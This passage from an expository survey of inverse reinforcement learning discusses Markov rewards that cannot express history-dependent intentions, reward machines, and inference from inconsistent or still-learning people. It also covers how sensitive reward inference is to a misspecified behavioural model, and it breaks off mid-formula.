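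At five o'clock on Tuesday the commuter is in her car outside the office and wants to drive straight home. At five o'clock on Thursday she is in the same place in the same traffic, but she wants to go via the station because she promised that morning to pick up a colleague there. If the state consists of her position, the time of day and the traffic, she is in the same state on both evenings, so a Markov reward has to give each route the same value on both.

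Taking turns raises the same difficulty. If two friends take turns paying for lunch, who should pay today depends on who paid last time, whatever the bill comes to. Plans already made matter too. Someone who decided last week to spend the summer in Italy rather than Norway now wants an Italian phrasebook, although nothing outside her head has changed.

### Intentions as commitments

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as elements of partial plans like the traveller's, which leave many details open but guide later reasoning. Once she has settled on Italy, she stops comparing it with Norway, thinks about how to get there, and dismisses options that would rule the trip out. Bratman (2017) writes in *Rational Planning Agency* that "prior partial plans settle practical questions".

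People plan this way partly because deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. Settled plans also let them coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. An intention can still lapse, as when someone who means to see a film drops the plan because the cinema has closed.

A commitment can even favour an action that looks worse when the time comes to act. Suppose the colleague covers the commuter's morning shift in return for the lift. The commuter values the morning off at 40 and the detour at −15. By evening she has already had the morning off, so if she looks only ahead, driving straight home is better by 15. The philosopher David Gauthier, quoted in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff, 2022), holds that it is rational to make such a commitment and then consider only actions compatible with it, provided that the person expects to do better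 than if they had made no commitment. The commuter meets this condition because the whole arrangement is worth 40 − 15 = 25 to her. An IRL algorithm given data only from her evenings might explain the detour by assigning a reward to being at the station, and an agent trained on that reward might drive her there when nobody needs a lift.

Not everyone accepts that intentions are a distinct kind of mental state. *For a science of layered mechanisms* criticises models inspired by Bratman and holds that an intention is simply a goal that has passed through evaluation and is driving action or ready to drive it. This dispute makes little difference to IRL, because on either view what the commuter is ready to do at five o'clock depends on what happened earlier.

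### Tea one day, coffee the next

Suppose a person has one hot drink each morning and likes a change. If she had tea yesterday she wants coffee today, and the other way round. She follows this pattern on nine mornings in ten and slips on the tenth. A researcher records her choices with a single state, "in the kitchen in the morning". Over a long record she chooses each drink half the time, so under Boltzmann choice

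β · (R(tea) − R(coffee)) = ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0.

IRL infers that she is indifferent, and observing more mornings would only strengthen that inference. An agent acting on the inferred reward may serve tea every day, which would be wrong every morning after the first. An agent that tossed a coin would be right half the time, and one that alternated would always be right, but all three would earn the same inferred reward.

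Adding yesterday's drink to the state repairs this. There are now two states, and each is the mirror image of the other, so the future is equally good after either drink and the difference in Q is just the difference in reward. With β = 1, the results are:

| Mornings | Tea | Coffee | Inferred reward of tea minus coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| After tea | 10% | 90% | −2.20 |
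| After coffee | 90% | 10% | +2.20 |

An agent that maximises the new reward alternates the drinks.

If she switches drinks every day for ten mornings, her record contains nine switches. An indifferent person would make those nine choices with probability 0.5⁹, while someone who switches nine times in ten would make them with probability 0.9⁹, which is about 198 times as high. The record is therefore evidence that she tends to switch, but the single-state model cannot use it because, as with the commuter's two routes, the model does not include the order of the mornings.

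This person's reward never changes, because a liking for variety can be as stable as a liking for tea. Someone whose taste changed from coffee to tea after a year would also choose each drink half the time over two years. If yesterday's drink were added to the state, IRL would wrongly infer that she likes repetition, because she nearly always has the same drink as the day before.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

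Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* which tasks a designer can convey to a learning agent with a Markov reward. They considered tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions, and proved that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

One example is the intention "always move in the same direction" in a grid where the state is the agent's position. The agent can start in any of the four directions, but after that the right move in a given square depends on which direction it has been taking.

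Another example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Suppose a person has one drink in the morning and one in the afternoon, and wants one tea and one coffee a day, in either order. To rank tea then coffee above two teas, the afternoon reward must be higher for coffee than for tea, but to rank coffee then tea above two coffees, it must be lower. No reward can satisfy both conditions unless the afternoon state includes what she drank that morning.

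A designer could express one acceptable order by rewarding tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon. An agent that followed this reward perfectly would serve her well. But if the tea ran out one morning and she had coffee, the reward would still favour coffee in the afternoon.

To estimate how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The sets were random and not based on what people want, so the experiment doesn't show how often this problem would arise when IRL is used with people.

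They also prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. This result is relevant to Russell's argument that rewards carry over to new circumstances.

### Fairness, risk and keeping options open

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines tasks that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what an agent is able to do. Skalse and Abate count a reward as expressing a task only if it ranks all policies correctly. A weaker standard would require only that the reward make one chosen policy the best, which a Markov reward can always do if that policy is deterministic and depends only on the state. They prefer the stricter standard because training seldom finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones.

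They proved that a single Markov reward can express a trade-off between several objectives only if the trade-off is a weighted sum. Suppose a parent has four biscuits for two children and wants the child who gets fewer to get as many as possible. In splits of 4–0, 2–2 and 0–4, that child gets 0, 2 and 0 biscuits, so the parent prefers the even split. A weighted sum with equal weights scores all three splits the same, and one with unequal weights favours an uneven split. If the parent hands out the biscuits one at a time, the next should go to whichever child has had fewer, so the right choice depends on the past.

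Attitudes to risk can also depend on the past. Most people would prefer a certain $900,000 to an even chance of $2 million or nothing, and economists represent this with a utility that rises more slowly as the amount grows. Skalse and Abate proved that if the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce the effect of applying such a utility to the total of another reward, over all possible sequences of states and actions. Whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much one has already won. A Markov reward can still work in an environment that branches like a tree, where only one path leads to each state and the history can therefore be worked out from the state. But a designer would need to know that environment in detail to write the reward, and the reward would no longer produce the same behaviour in other environments.

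Skalse and Abate's third group, *modal* tasks, concerns what an agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction to always remain able to return to its starting point. A designer can express this in any particular environment by penalising every state from which there is no way back, but no ordinary reward expresses it in all environments. A reward that penalises the far bank of a river because there is no way to cross back will be wrong once someone builds a bridge. Making the reward depend on past states would not help, because the missing information is about which routes exist now.

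### When preferences over histories reduce to a Markov reward

According to the *reward hypothesis*, proposed by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a person's preferences for this to hold. They start with preferences over whole histories, including lotteries between histories, and use four standard conditions from decision theory:

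- Completeness: the person can compare any two prospects, even if only to judge them equally good.
- Transitivity: her preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a 30 per cent chance of the apple to a 30 per cent chance of the banana when the alternative is the same in both lotteries.
- Continuity: for any three prospects in order of preference, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.

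If her preferences satisfy these conditions, there is a utility function u over histories. The reward for a step t after a history h is then the amount of utility it adds:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

So a reward function always exists under these four conditions, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. If the same first step t precedes two histories A and B, then

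u(t, A) − u(t, B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)),

where γ(t) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A shared first step may shrink the difference between A and B, or remove it, but it must not reverse it.

Promises violate this condition. Suppose A is driving straight home and B is driving by way of the station. Without a promise, A is better by 15. If t is the promise to collect the colleague, B might be better by 30. The equation then becomes −30 = γ(t) · 15, so γ(t) would have to be −2, which is not allowed.

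The conflict disappears if the state records whether a promise is outstanding. Driving straight home with a promise outstanding is then a different history from driving straight home without one, so it can have a different utility.

Bowling and colleagues find the same pattern in examples from earlier research. The task of using each action in exactly one state violates the fifth condition, and adding information to the state fixes the violation. They also describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If it strongly enough dislikes variation in its total, it should choose the opposite of what it received. No Markov reward can produce this behaviour unless the state includes the first result.

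### Putting the history into the state

The standard reply to the objection is that the state can always include history. If the state contains the whole history, a reward that depends on history is also a reward that depends on the state. The reply works mathematically for promises, turns and plans, as long as the person's preferences over histories satisfy the first four conditions.

The reply does not cover every task in the previous sections. Modal tasks depend on which routes exist, not on the past. Some notions of fairness violate the independence condition, and then even a reward that depends on the whole history may fail. Suppose the parent has one sweet that cannot be divided and would rather toss a coin than give it to either child. If only the outcome earns reward, the toss is worth the average of the two outcomes and cannot be better than both. The parent would need a separate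 reward for having tossed the coin.

Even where the reply succeeds, it is expensive. Suppose a person chooses among five drinks each morning, and a researcher has recorded 1,000 mornings, or nearly three years. The number of states grows fivefold with each extra day of memory:

| Days remembered | States | Average choices per state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 5 | 200 |
| 2 | 25 | 40 |
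| 3 | 125 | 8 |
| 4 | 625 | 1.6 |

With five drinks there are four differences in reward to estimate in each state, so a memory of four days requires estimating 2,500 numbers from 1,000 choices. Some sequences of drinks will be common and others will never occur, so the record will contain no evidence about many states. Abel and colleagues gave this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards, since it is unclear whether an agent could reasonably learn a reward that depends on a long history.

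If the state contains the whole history, a person is in a new state every morning. A reward of 1 for whatever she chose that morning and 0 for everything else then fits the record, but it doesn't help predict what she will choose tomorrow. Inverse reinforcement learning can learn from past choices only if it treats some different histories as the same.

The researcher therefore has to decide which parts of the past matter. Even a long diary of drinks does not contain a promise made over the telephone three weeks ago. If the researcher leaves out something important, the inferred reward will average over cases where the person wants different things, as it did with tea and coffee. Irrelevant details also do harm, because they spread the data more thinly and give the algorithm more features to rely on by accident. The agent also needs access to the same facts when it acts.

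### Reward machines

*Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a more compact form of memory. A *reward machine* has a small number of internal states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward function for each state.

The main example is a robot that has to deliver coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The reward machine starts in state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up coffee. If the robot reaches the office while the machine is in u₁, it gets a reward of 1 and the task ends. It gets nothing for reaching the office without coffee. If it steps on a decoration in either state, the task ends with no reward. This reward depends on history if the state is only the robot's position, but it is Markov if the state also includes the machine's state, so ordinary reinforcement learning then works.

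The commuter's promise also needs only two internal states, "nothing promised" and "promise outstanding". Making the promise moves the machine to the second state, and either collecting the colleague or getting a message that he no longer needs a lift moves it back. If the promise is outstanding for a month, the machine stays in the second state throughout, whereas a day-by-day record would have to cover the whole month.

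The drinks can also require far fewer states. Suppose that all that matters about the last four days is how recently she had coffee. The machine then needs one state for each day on which she might last have had it, and one for not having had it in that time. That makes five states instead of 625, and an average of 200 choices per state instead of 1.6.

Extra states also slow the agent's training, but Toro Icarte and colleagues found a way to reduce this delay. After each step, the agent calculates the reward it would have received in every other internal state. A trip to the office without coffee brings no reward, but it still helps the agent learn the way there.

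A reward machine has a finite number of states, so it can count only up to a fixed maximum. For example, it could not represent the wish to return every favour one has received if the number of favours had no limit. Standard reward machines also give the same reward whenever the same event occurs in the same internal state. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to rewards that vary by chance.

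A more serious limitation for IRL is that, in the basic method, the designer has to list the relevant events and supply a function that detects them. Detecting that a robot has reached the coffee machine in a simulated office is much easier than detecting that someone has made a promise or quietly given up a plan. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) presents a method for learning the reward machine itself from preferences, and *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents one that uses IRL.

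### Which version of the objection survives

In principle, IRL can mostly handle intentions that depend on history. If a person has consistent preferences over whole histories, some reward function represents those preferences, and that reward is Markov if the state includes enough of the history. The definition of IRL allows the state to include promises.

One part of the objection in principle still holds, because it challenges the completeness condition. Bowling and colleagues distinguish judging two things equally good from having no preference between them at all. Before Flint's engineer built his wind monitor, he may have had no preference between founding a company and keeping a hobby, because he hadn't learned what either would involve. If so, no reward function represented his preferences at that time, however much history it included. A defender of IRL could answer that he had a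 preference all along and only discovered it later. Flint's account doesn't show which description is right.

The objection is much stronger against IRL as researchers usually practise it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) says that one limitation of representing preferences by reward functions is that Markov rewards cannot express preferences that extend over time, and suggests reward machines as one alternative. Skalse and Abate say that most reward-learning algorithms try to fit a single Markov reward, and that this model is wrong in many situations. Researchers often choose a state description to help predict what will happen next in the environment, and a description that predicts traffic well enough can easily omit a promise someone has made.

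Reward models for language models are a partial exception because their state is the text so far. That text includes a promise made earlier in the same conversation, but not one made in a previous conversation or to somebody else.

A researcher can test for the problem by adding a feature of the past to the state and checking whether the model predicts new choices better. With the tea drinker, adding yesterday's drink would raise the accuracy of the best guess from 50 to 90 per cent. But better prediction would not prove that her reward depends on history. If a person is still learning which drink she likes, her choices will also depend on what she has already tried, even if her reward never changes.

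## What is inferred from people who are still learning or who plan inconsistently

People's behaviour can change while their reward stays the same, either because they are still learning what they like or because they make plans and abandon them when temptation is near. If the behavioural model in IRL leaves out these possibilities, the algorithm has to attribute the change to the reward or to noise, and either can lead it to infer the wrong reward.

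### Plans that give way to temptation

Standard IRL assumes *exponential discounting*, which applies the same discount factor, γ, to every step of delay. If two rewards are delayed by the same amount, their values shrink in the same proportion, so the person never changes her mind about which is better. Experiments in psychology and economics suggest that *hyperbolic discounting* describes people better. In its simplest form, a reward r that is d steps away has a present value of r / (1 + d).

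Suppose a woman is walking to lunch. A doughnut from a shop on her way is worth 5 to her, and a meal at a vegetarian café one step past the shop is worth 8.

| Steps to the doughnut shop | Present value of doughnut | Present value of café meal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.67 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

She plans to eat at the café, but when she reaches the shop, she buys a doughnut instead. A researcher who saw her stop and assumed exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 would infer that the café meal was worth less than 5 / 0.9, or about 5.6.

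*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after exercising are worth 30. She discounts a reward t steps away by dividing it by t + 1. Before she joins, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home. An optimal planner with exponential discounting would never join and then go home unless joining brought some benefit of its own. IRL that assumes such a planner might infer that she likes buying memberships, and an agent trained on the inferred reward might buy her another one.

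Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals. Skalse and Abate find that for every other kind, IRL generally cannot learn enough about the reward to identify the right optimal policy, even if the researcher knows how the person discounts. Suppose the woman foresees that she would never exercise, so she doesn't join. Someone for whom the benefits were worth only 10 would not join either. Yet joining and exercising would leave her better off by 13 in total and the other person worse off by 7.

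### Inferring preferences from an inconsistent planner

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built hyperbolic discounting into Bayesian IRL. They assume Boltzmann choice, but the value of action a in state s, at a delay of d steps, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

where U is the undiscounted reward, k sets how steeply the person discounts, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. People differ in what they expect a′ to be. A *naive* planner expects to weigh her options later just as she does now, from a distance. A *sophisticated* planner knows that the delay will be 0 when she gets there and that the temptation will be strong.

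Evans and colleagues illustrate this with two walkers. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path towards a vegetarian café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way, although another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route to the café to avoid the temptation.

The algorithm infers from Alice's route that either her choices are very random or she is naive and likes the café more than doughnuts, though not too much more. The lunch example shows why. From three steps away, a naive walker plans to go to the café only if V/5 is more than 1.25, where V is the unknown value of the café meal. At the shop door, she stops only if V/2 is less than 5. For her to do both, V must be between 6.25 and 10.

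If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may instead have taken the detour to go there, not knowing it was closed. The algorithm therefore infers her beliefs together with her preferences, the type of planner, the discount rate and the amount of noise.

In another example, someone chose doughnuts on two outings and the café on one. A model that did not allow for inconsistent planning inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The model of Evans and colleagues, which did, gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café, because one of her routes looked like an attempt to avoid temptation.

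Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgements. When 120 participants had seen evidence that the walker liked the café, they rated temptation as the best explanation of routes like Alice's and Beth's. Without that evidence, other participants more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, in line with the model's inferences. But on the three outings, only 54 per cent of 50 participants thought the walker preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly divided. Agreement with participants also doesn't prove that an inference is right, and the researchers wanted a better standard in future work.

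The approach in "Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" avoids a serious mistake, which the paper illustrates with someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A model could predict every cigarette this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

Beginners also behave inconsistently, but they do so because they are still learning how valuable each action is. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulates demonstrators who initially value every action at zero and revise their estimates after each attempt.

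In the simplest example, one action usually produces an apple and the other a banana, and the demonstrator acts twice. Her first choice reveals nothing, because she doesn't know what either action does. But if she gets an apple and repeats the action, she probably likes apples. An experienced demonstrator reveals her taste through the action she chooses, so she reveals less as the actions become less reliable, and nothing if each action produces each fruit half the time. Even then, the beginner reveals as much as she would if the actions were reliable, because she still reacts to the fruit she got.

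Giles and Chan then used a grid with 25 possible reward functions, so the true one had a prior probability of 4 per cent. When the algorithm wrongly assumed that a learner's behaviour was fixed, it gave the true reward a probability barely above 4 per cent after 181 attempts. The opposite mistake, treating an experienced demonstrator as a learner, was about as harmful. Errors in the details of the learning rule usually did less damage. For one learner, the algorithm gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent across most of the range of incorrect settings for one parameter.

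With the right model, a learner could reveal more than an experienced demonstrator. In the grid, this happened when choices were fairly random (β = 2) but not when they were more consistent (β = 10). In another test, four reward functions differed only by potential shaping, so an experienced demonstrator would behave identically under all of them. When β was 5, the learner's behaviour identified the true one with near certainty. A learner compares actions she has tried with untried actions that she still values at zero, so the absolute size of a reward affects what she does next.

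These were all simulations, and the favourable results depend on knowing how the demonstrator learns. A real person's starting expectations are unlikely to be zero, and the researcher wouldn't know what they are. Many researchers already take the simpler precaution of letting demonstrators practise before recording them, which works for a task like flying a helicopter but not for finding out which career one wants.

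### Which action is best, and by how much

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer about a learner without knowing its exact learning rule. The learner receives a reward after each action. The observer, called the *predictor*, sees the states and actions but not the rewards, and re-estimates the learner's reward function at every step. Rewards are not discounted.

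The paper considers two kinds of learner. The first is a *no-regret* learner, whose average loss compared with always taking the best action vanishes over time. With a single state, her total regret after T steps satisfies

T · R*(a*) − Σ R*(aₜ) ≤ f(T),

where R* is the true reward, a* is the best action, aₜ is the action she takes at step t, and f(T)/T approaches zero. For example, if f(T) = √T, she may lose up to 10 over 100 steps and up to 100 over 10,000 steps, so her average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01. With several states, the comparison is with the best policy starting again from the beginning.

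For this learner, the predictor can assign a reward of 1 to her last action and 0 to all others at each step. The best action under this estimate is to repeat her last action, so the predictor's loss at each step equals her loss at the previous step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its first guess, made before it has seen her act, adds at most 1 to its loss, so its total loss is at most 1 + f(T). With several states, it copies her last action in each state, and the bound becomes |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states.

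This is imitation expressed as a reward function, and the predictor cannot do much better. Suppose there are two actions and the learner always takes the first. Her rewards could be 1 for the first and 0 for the second, or 0.5 for both, in which case she loses nothing by her choice. Her behaviour is the same either way, but the two reward functions are about 0.71 apart in straight-line distance, so any estimate must be at least 0.35 away from one of them. After 1,000 steps, the total error could be over 350, and it grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee slower growth in the error, either for the sizes of the rewards or for the Boltzmann probabilities they imply.

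The missing information matters in a new environment. If the first action becomes unavailable, someone whose rewards for the two actions are 0.5 and 0.5 loses nothing, but someone whose rewards are 1 and 0 can now get only 0.

The second kind of learner uses Boltzmann choice with an estimate R̂ₜ of her own rewards that improves over time:

P(aₜ = a) ∝ exp(β · R̂ₜ(a)), with Σ ‖R̂ₜ − R*‖ ≤ f(T).

The double bars stand for the largest error for any action, and f(T) grows no faster than T^α for some α between 0 and 1. Such a learner keeps taking inferior actions occasionally, so an observer can infer differences in reward from how often it takes each action, as is usual with Boltzmann choice.

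Here the predictor uses the proportion of times the person has taken each action so far. Suppose she tries two new teas equally often for 30 mornings and then chooses the first tea on 80 per cent of mornings. With β = 1, the true difference in reward is ln 4, or 1.39. Because the first 30 mornings stay in the record but make up a shrinking share of it, the predictor estimates a difference of 0.62 after 60 mornings, 1.21 after 300 and 1.37 after 3,000.

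For a single state, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − ε, the predictor's total error is at most

(2/β) · Σ (1/κₜ) · √(2 ln(2|A|(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + Σ (1/κₜ) · f(t − 1)/(t − 1).

Here |A| is the number of actions. The sums start once the learner has tried every action. The first term comes from estimating her probabilities from a limited number of choices, and the second comes from her own mistakes about what she likes. If her total mistakes grow as √T, the first term grows as √(T log T) and the second as √T, so the average error approaches zero.

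κₜ is the smallest probability of any action, either in the record so far or in the behaviour she is approaching. If β is 1 and one of two actions is better by 5, she eventually takes the worse one about once in 149 choices, so 1/κ is about 149. The guarantee is therefore weak for people who rarely make mistakes.

With several states, a similar bound applies to errors in Q, the value of each action including its later consequences. This bound gives more weight to the states the learner visits most. Both bounds also assume that the action values in each state add up to a fixed total, since the learner's choices reveal only the differences between them.

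Two conjectures by Abdel Sadek and colleagues remain open. They conjecture that some algorithm can limit the total KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, between the inferred and true Boltzmann policies. The limit would be of order β√(|A|T) with one state, and β√T times a polynomial in |S| and |A| with several. They prove that a guarantee of this kind would also limit the loss from acting on the inferred reward. The existing bound for one state already implies that the predictor eventually finds a nearly best action, because if every inferred reward is within e of the true one, the action that appears best is at most 2e worse than the best one. The conjectured bounds would also cover the early steps and would not weaken when some actions are rare.

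### Has the reward changed, or something else?

Suppose the commuter took the ring road for a year and has taken the coast road ever since. She may have come to value the scenery. She may believe, wrongly, that the ring road still has roadworks. Or a bakery on the coast road may tempt her every morning, although she would rather arrive early.

These explanations can be tested. If she had a false belief about traffic, an accurate traffic report should send her back to the ring road. If the bakery tempts her, she should choose the ring road when she has to commit to a route the night before. If her reward has changed, neither test should make a difference. Such data can therefore help separate a changed reward from a changed belief or a bias, if a researcher can assume that people respond to these situations as expected.

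It might seem better to learn that assumption from data too. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot supply it. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, their term for the behavioural model that turns a reward into actions, including any mistakes. Many different pairs produce the same actions:

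| Behavioural model | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans well but gives in to temptation | Prefers to arrive early |
| Does the opposite of what that model would do | Prefers to arrive late |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
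| Does the same things whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

The model in the second row predicts for each reward what the first model predicts for its negative, so the two reversals cancel. In fact, any reward fits her behaviour if the researcher can choose the behavioural model freely. Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the researcher already knows exactly what she would do in every state, so more observation cannot help. This problem is therefore worse than the ambiguity that remains under a correct behavioural model, which demonstrations in other environments can reduce. Whatever policy an agent follows, at least one reward that fits her behaviour would give it at least half the largest possible regret.

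Scientists usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. For any pair that fits, a short program can produce the person's behaviour by applying the model to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the shortest description of that behaviour. The pairs in the last three rows of the table need only that description and a little extra code, so they are among the simplest that fit.

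A realistic pair seems to need more code. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic model has to specify the strength of this bias and of many others. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so even a complete description of behaviour leaves choices to make. These are reasons to expect the realistic pair to be more complex, but Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture this, and program length also depends on the programming language. Their result about the second row is firmer. Reversing both the model and the reward takes very little code, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether the commuter likes or hates arriving early.

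They conclude that IRL needs *normative assumptions* about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that observation cannot establish these assumptions. They note that people often agree when judging one another's irrationality, and infer that people must already share some of these assumptions.

This shows that the choice of behavioural model is partly a judgement about what people really want, though it is no objection to using IRL with a fixed model. Some of the assumptions are easy to accept. Boltzmann choice with a positive β rules out the second row by assuming that people tend to choose what is better for them. Others are more controversial. Evans and colleagues treat undiscounted reward as Alice's real preference, so the doughnut was a lapse. Someone else could explain the same walk by saying that she really wanted the doughnut and that her earlier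 plan was the mistake.

### How much a slightly wrong model matters

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions that a behavioural model can be improved by adding detail by hand, as Evans and colleagues did, or by learning the model from data. Some error will remain either way, and researchers have reached different conclusions about how much harm it does.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in an inferred reward by how much its ranking of policies differs from the true reward's. An error of 0 means the same ranking, 1 means the opposite ranking, and about 0.5 means that the two rewards are unrelated. They prove that if the reward can be any function of states and actions, no behavioural model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, such as Boltzmann choice, can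 guarantee an error below 1 if the person departs from it even slightly.

Suppose β is 1 and the commuter has two routes. She takes route A 50.25 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.01 more to her than route B, and 49.75 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. A shift of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred ranking. This mistake barely matters to her because the routes are worth almost the same, but the measure depends only on the ranking, not on the size of the difference. Restricting the rewards to a fixed overall size does not solve the problem, because most of that size could come from rewards that cancel out, as in potential shaping.

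In the earlier example of the commuter's bridge, rewards that cancelled under one discount factor did not cancel under another. If the rewards are large, even a small error in the discount factor has this effect. Suppose the researcher assumes γ is 0.91 when the commuter's is 0.90. IRL could return a reward of 9,100 for driving onto the bridge and −10,000 for leaving it. These cancel under the assumed discount factor, but under hers every crossing appears worth 100. Skalse and Abate prove that the same happens with any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small. An error in β is harmless by this measure because it only rescales the reward.

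These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards that are badly confused with each other is enough to rule out a guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the problems, as long as the set still includes the true reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had already found a more favourable answer under stronger assumptions. They also prove that when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model of the human can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof uses a demonstrator whose bias affects exactly the actions that happen to be in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

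For their positive result, they describe the reward by a set of parameters, θ, and assume that only one value of θ fits the data best. They also assume that the logarithm of each action's probability is *strongly concave* in θ. This means that a graph of it curves downwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount, c. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between actual and assumed behaviour,

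where the average is over the states the person visits. A better behavioural model therefore tightens the limit on the error.

The guarantee can be weak even when the error in the discount factor is small. For a mistaken discount factor, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence by 2|A|R_max / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) times the difference between γ₁ and γ₂, where R_max is the largest possible reward. With four actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.91, the bound is about 8.9. For comparison, the divergence between someone who always takes the same one of four actions and someone who chooses at random is only 1.4.

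The experiments are more encouraging than the bound. They simulated demonstrators who underestimated the chance of slipping in a small grid, who were short-sighted, or who were still learning to land a spacecraft in a video game. Small differences between the assumed and actual behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The experiments also used landings from ten people, who often crashed because they misjudged gravity, and a policy trained to imitate those people. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the assumed behaviour moved from near-optimal flying towards this imitation.

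The positive and negative theorems are compatible. If we average the concavity condition over a person's actions, we get

KL divergence between behaviour under θ and under θ′ ≥ (c/2) × squared distance between θ and θ′.

Hong and colleagues assume that very different rewards always produce clearly different behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that a model tolerates small errors exactly when it has this kind of property, and that the usual models lack it when the reward can be any function. The two papers also measure errors differently. Skalse and Abate object that the distance between reward functions can mislead, because two reward functions with very small values can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders.

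The condition is much easier to meet when few parameters are unknown. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, only one number was unknown, either the value of reaching a goal or the position of the landing pad. With many unknown parameters, the condition as stated requires every choice to reveal all of them. For example, someone's choice of breakfast would have to show how much they dislike traffic. The good results therefore apply best to narrow tasks, where the researcher already knows most of what the person wants.

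Hong and colleagues' results may differ from those of Giles and Chan because the experiments were set up differently. Giles and Chan used demonstrators who started learning from scratch and 25 possible rewards, and found that the wrong model of a learner left IRL with almost no information. Hong and colleagues varied how much training the demonstrator had already had, and found small errors when its behaviour was still close to the model.

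Irrational behaviour can lead to better inferences than an optimal expert's behaviour if the researcher knows the type of irrationality. Hong and colleagues report this 2021 finding by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan. Take Alice's lunch as an example. If someone who doesn't discount walks past the doughnuts to the café, we learn only that the café meal is worth more than 5. If Alice stops for a doughnut, and we know that she is naive and how steeply she discounts, we learn that the meal is worth between 6.25 and 10. If we wrongly assume that she doesn't discount, we infer from the same stop that the meal is worth less than 5.

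## Methods that infer changing or history-dependent rewards

When the commuter takes the ring road for a year and then the coast road for a year, a researcher could stop assuming that her reward is fixed. But if the reward can change in any way at all, there is nothing left to infer. Shehab and colleagues show this with a version of Cao and colleagues' formula in which the reward can differ at every time step t:

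Rₜ(s, a) = ln πₜ(a | s) + vₜ(s) − γ · Σ T(s′ | s, a) · vₜ₊₁(s′)

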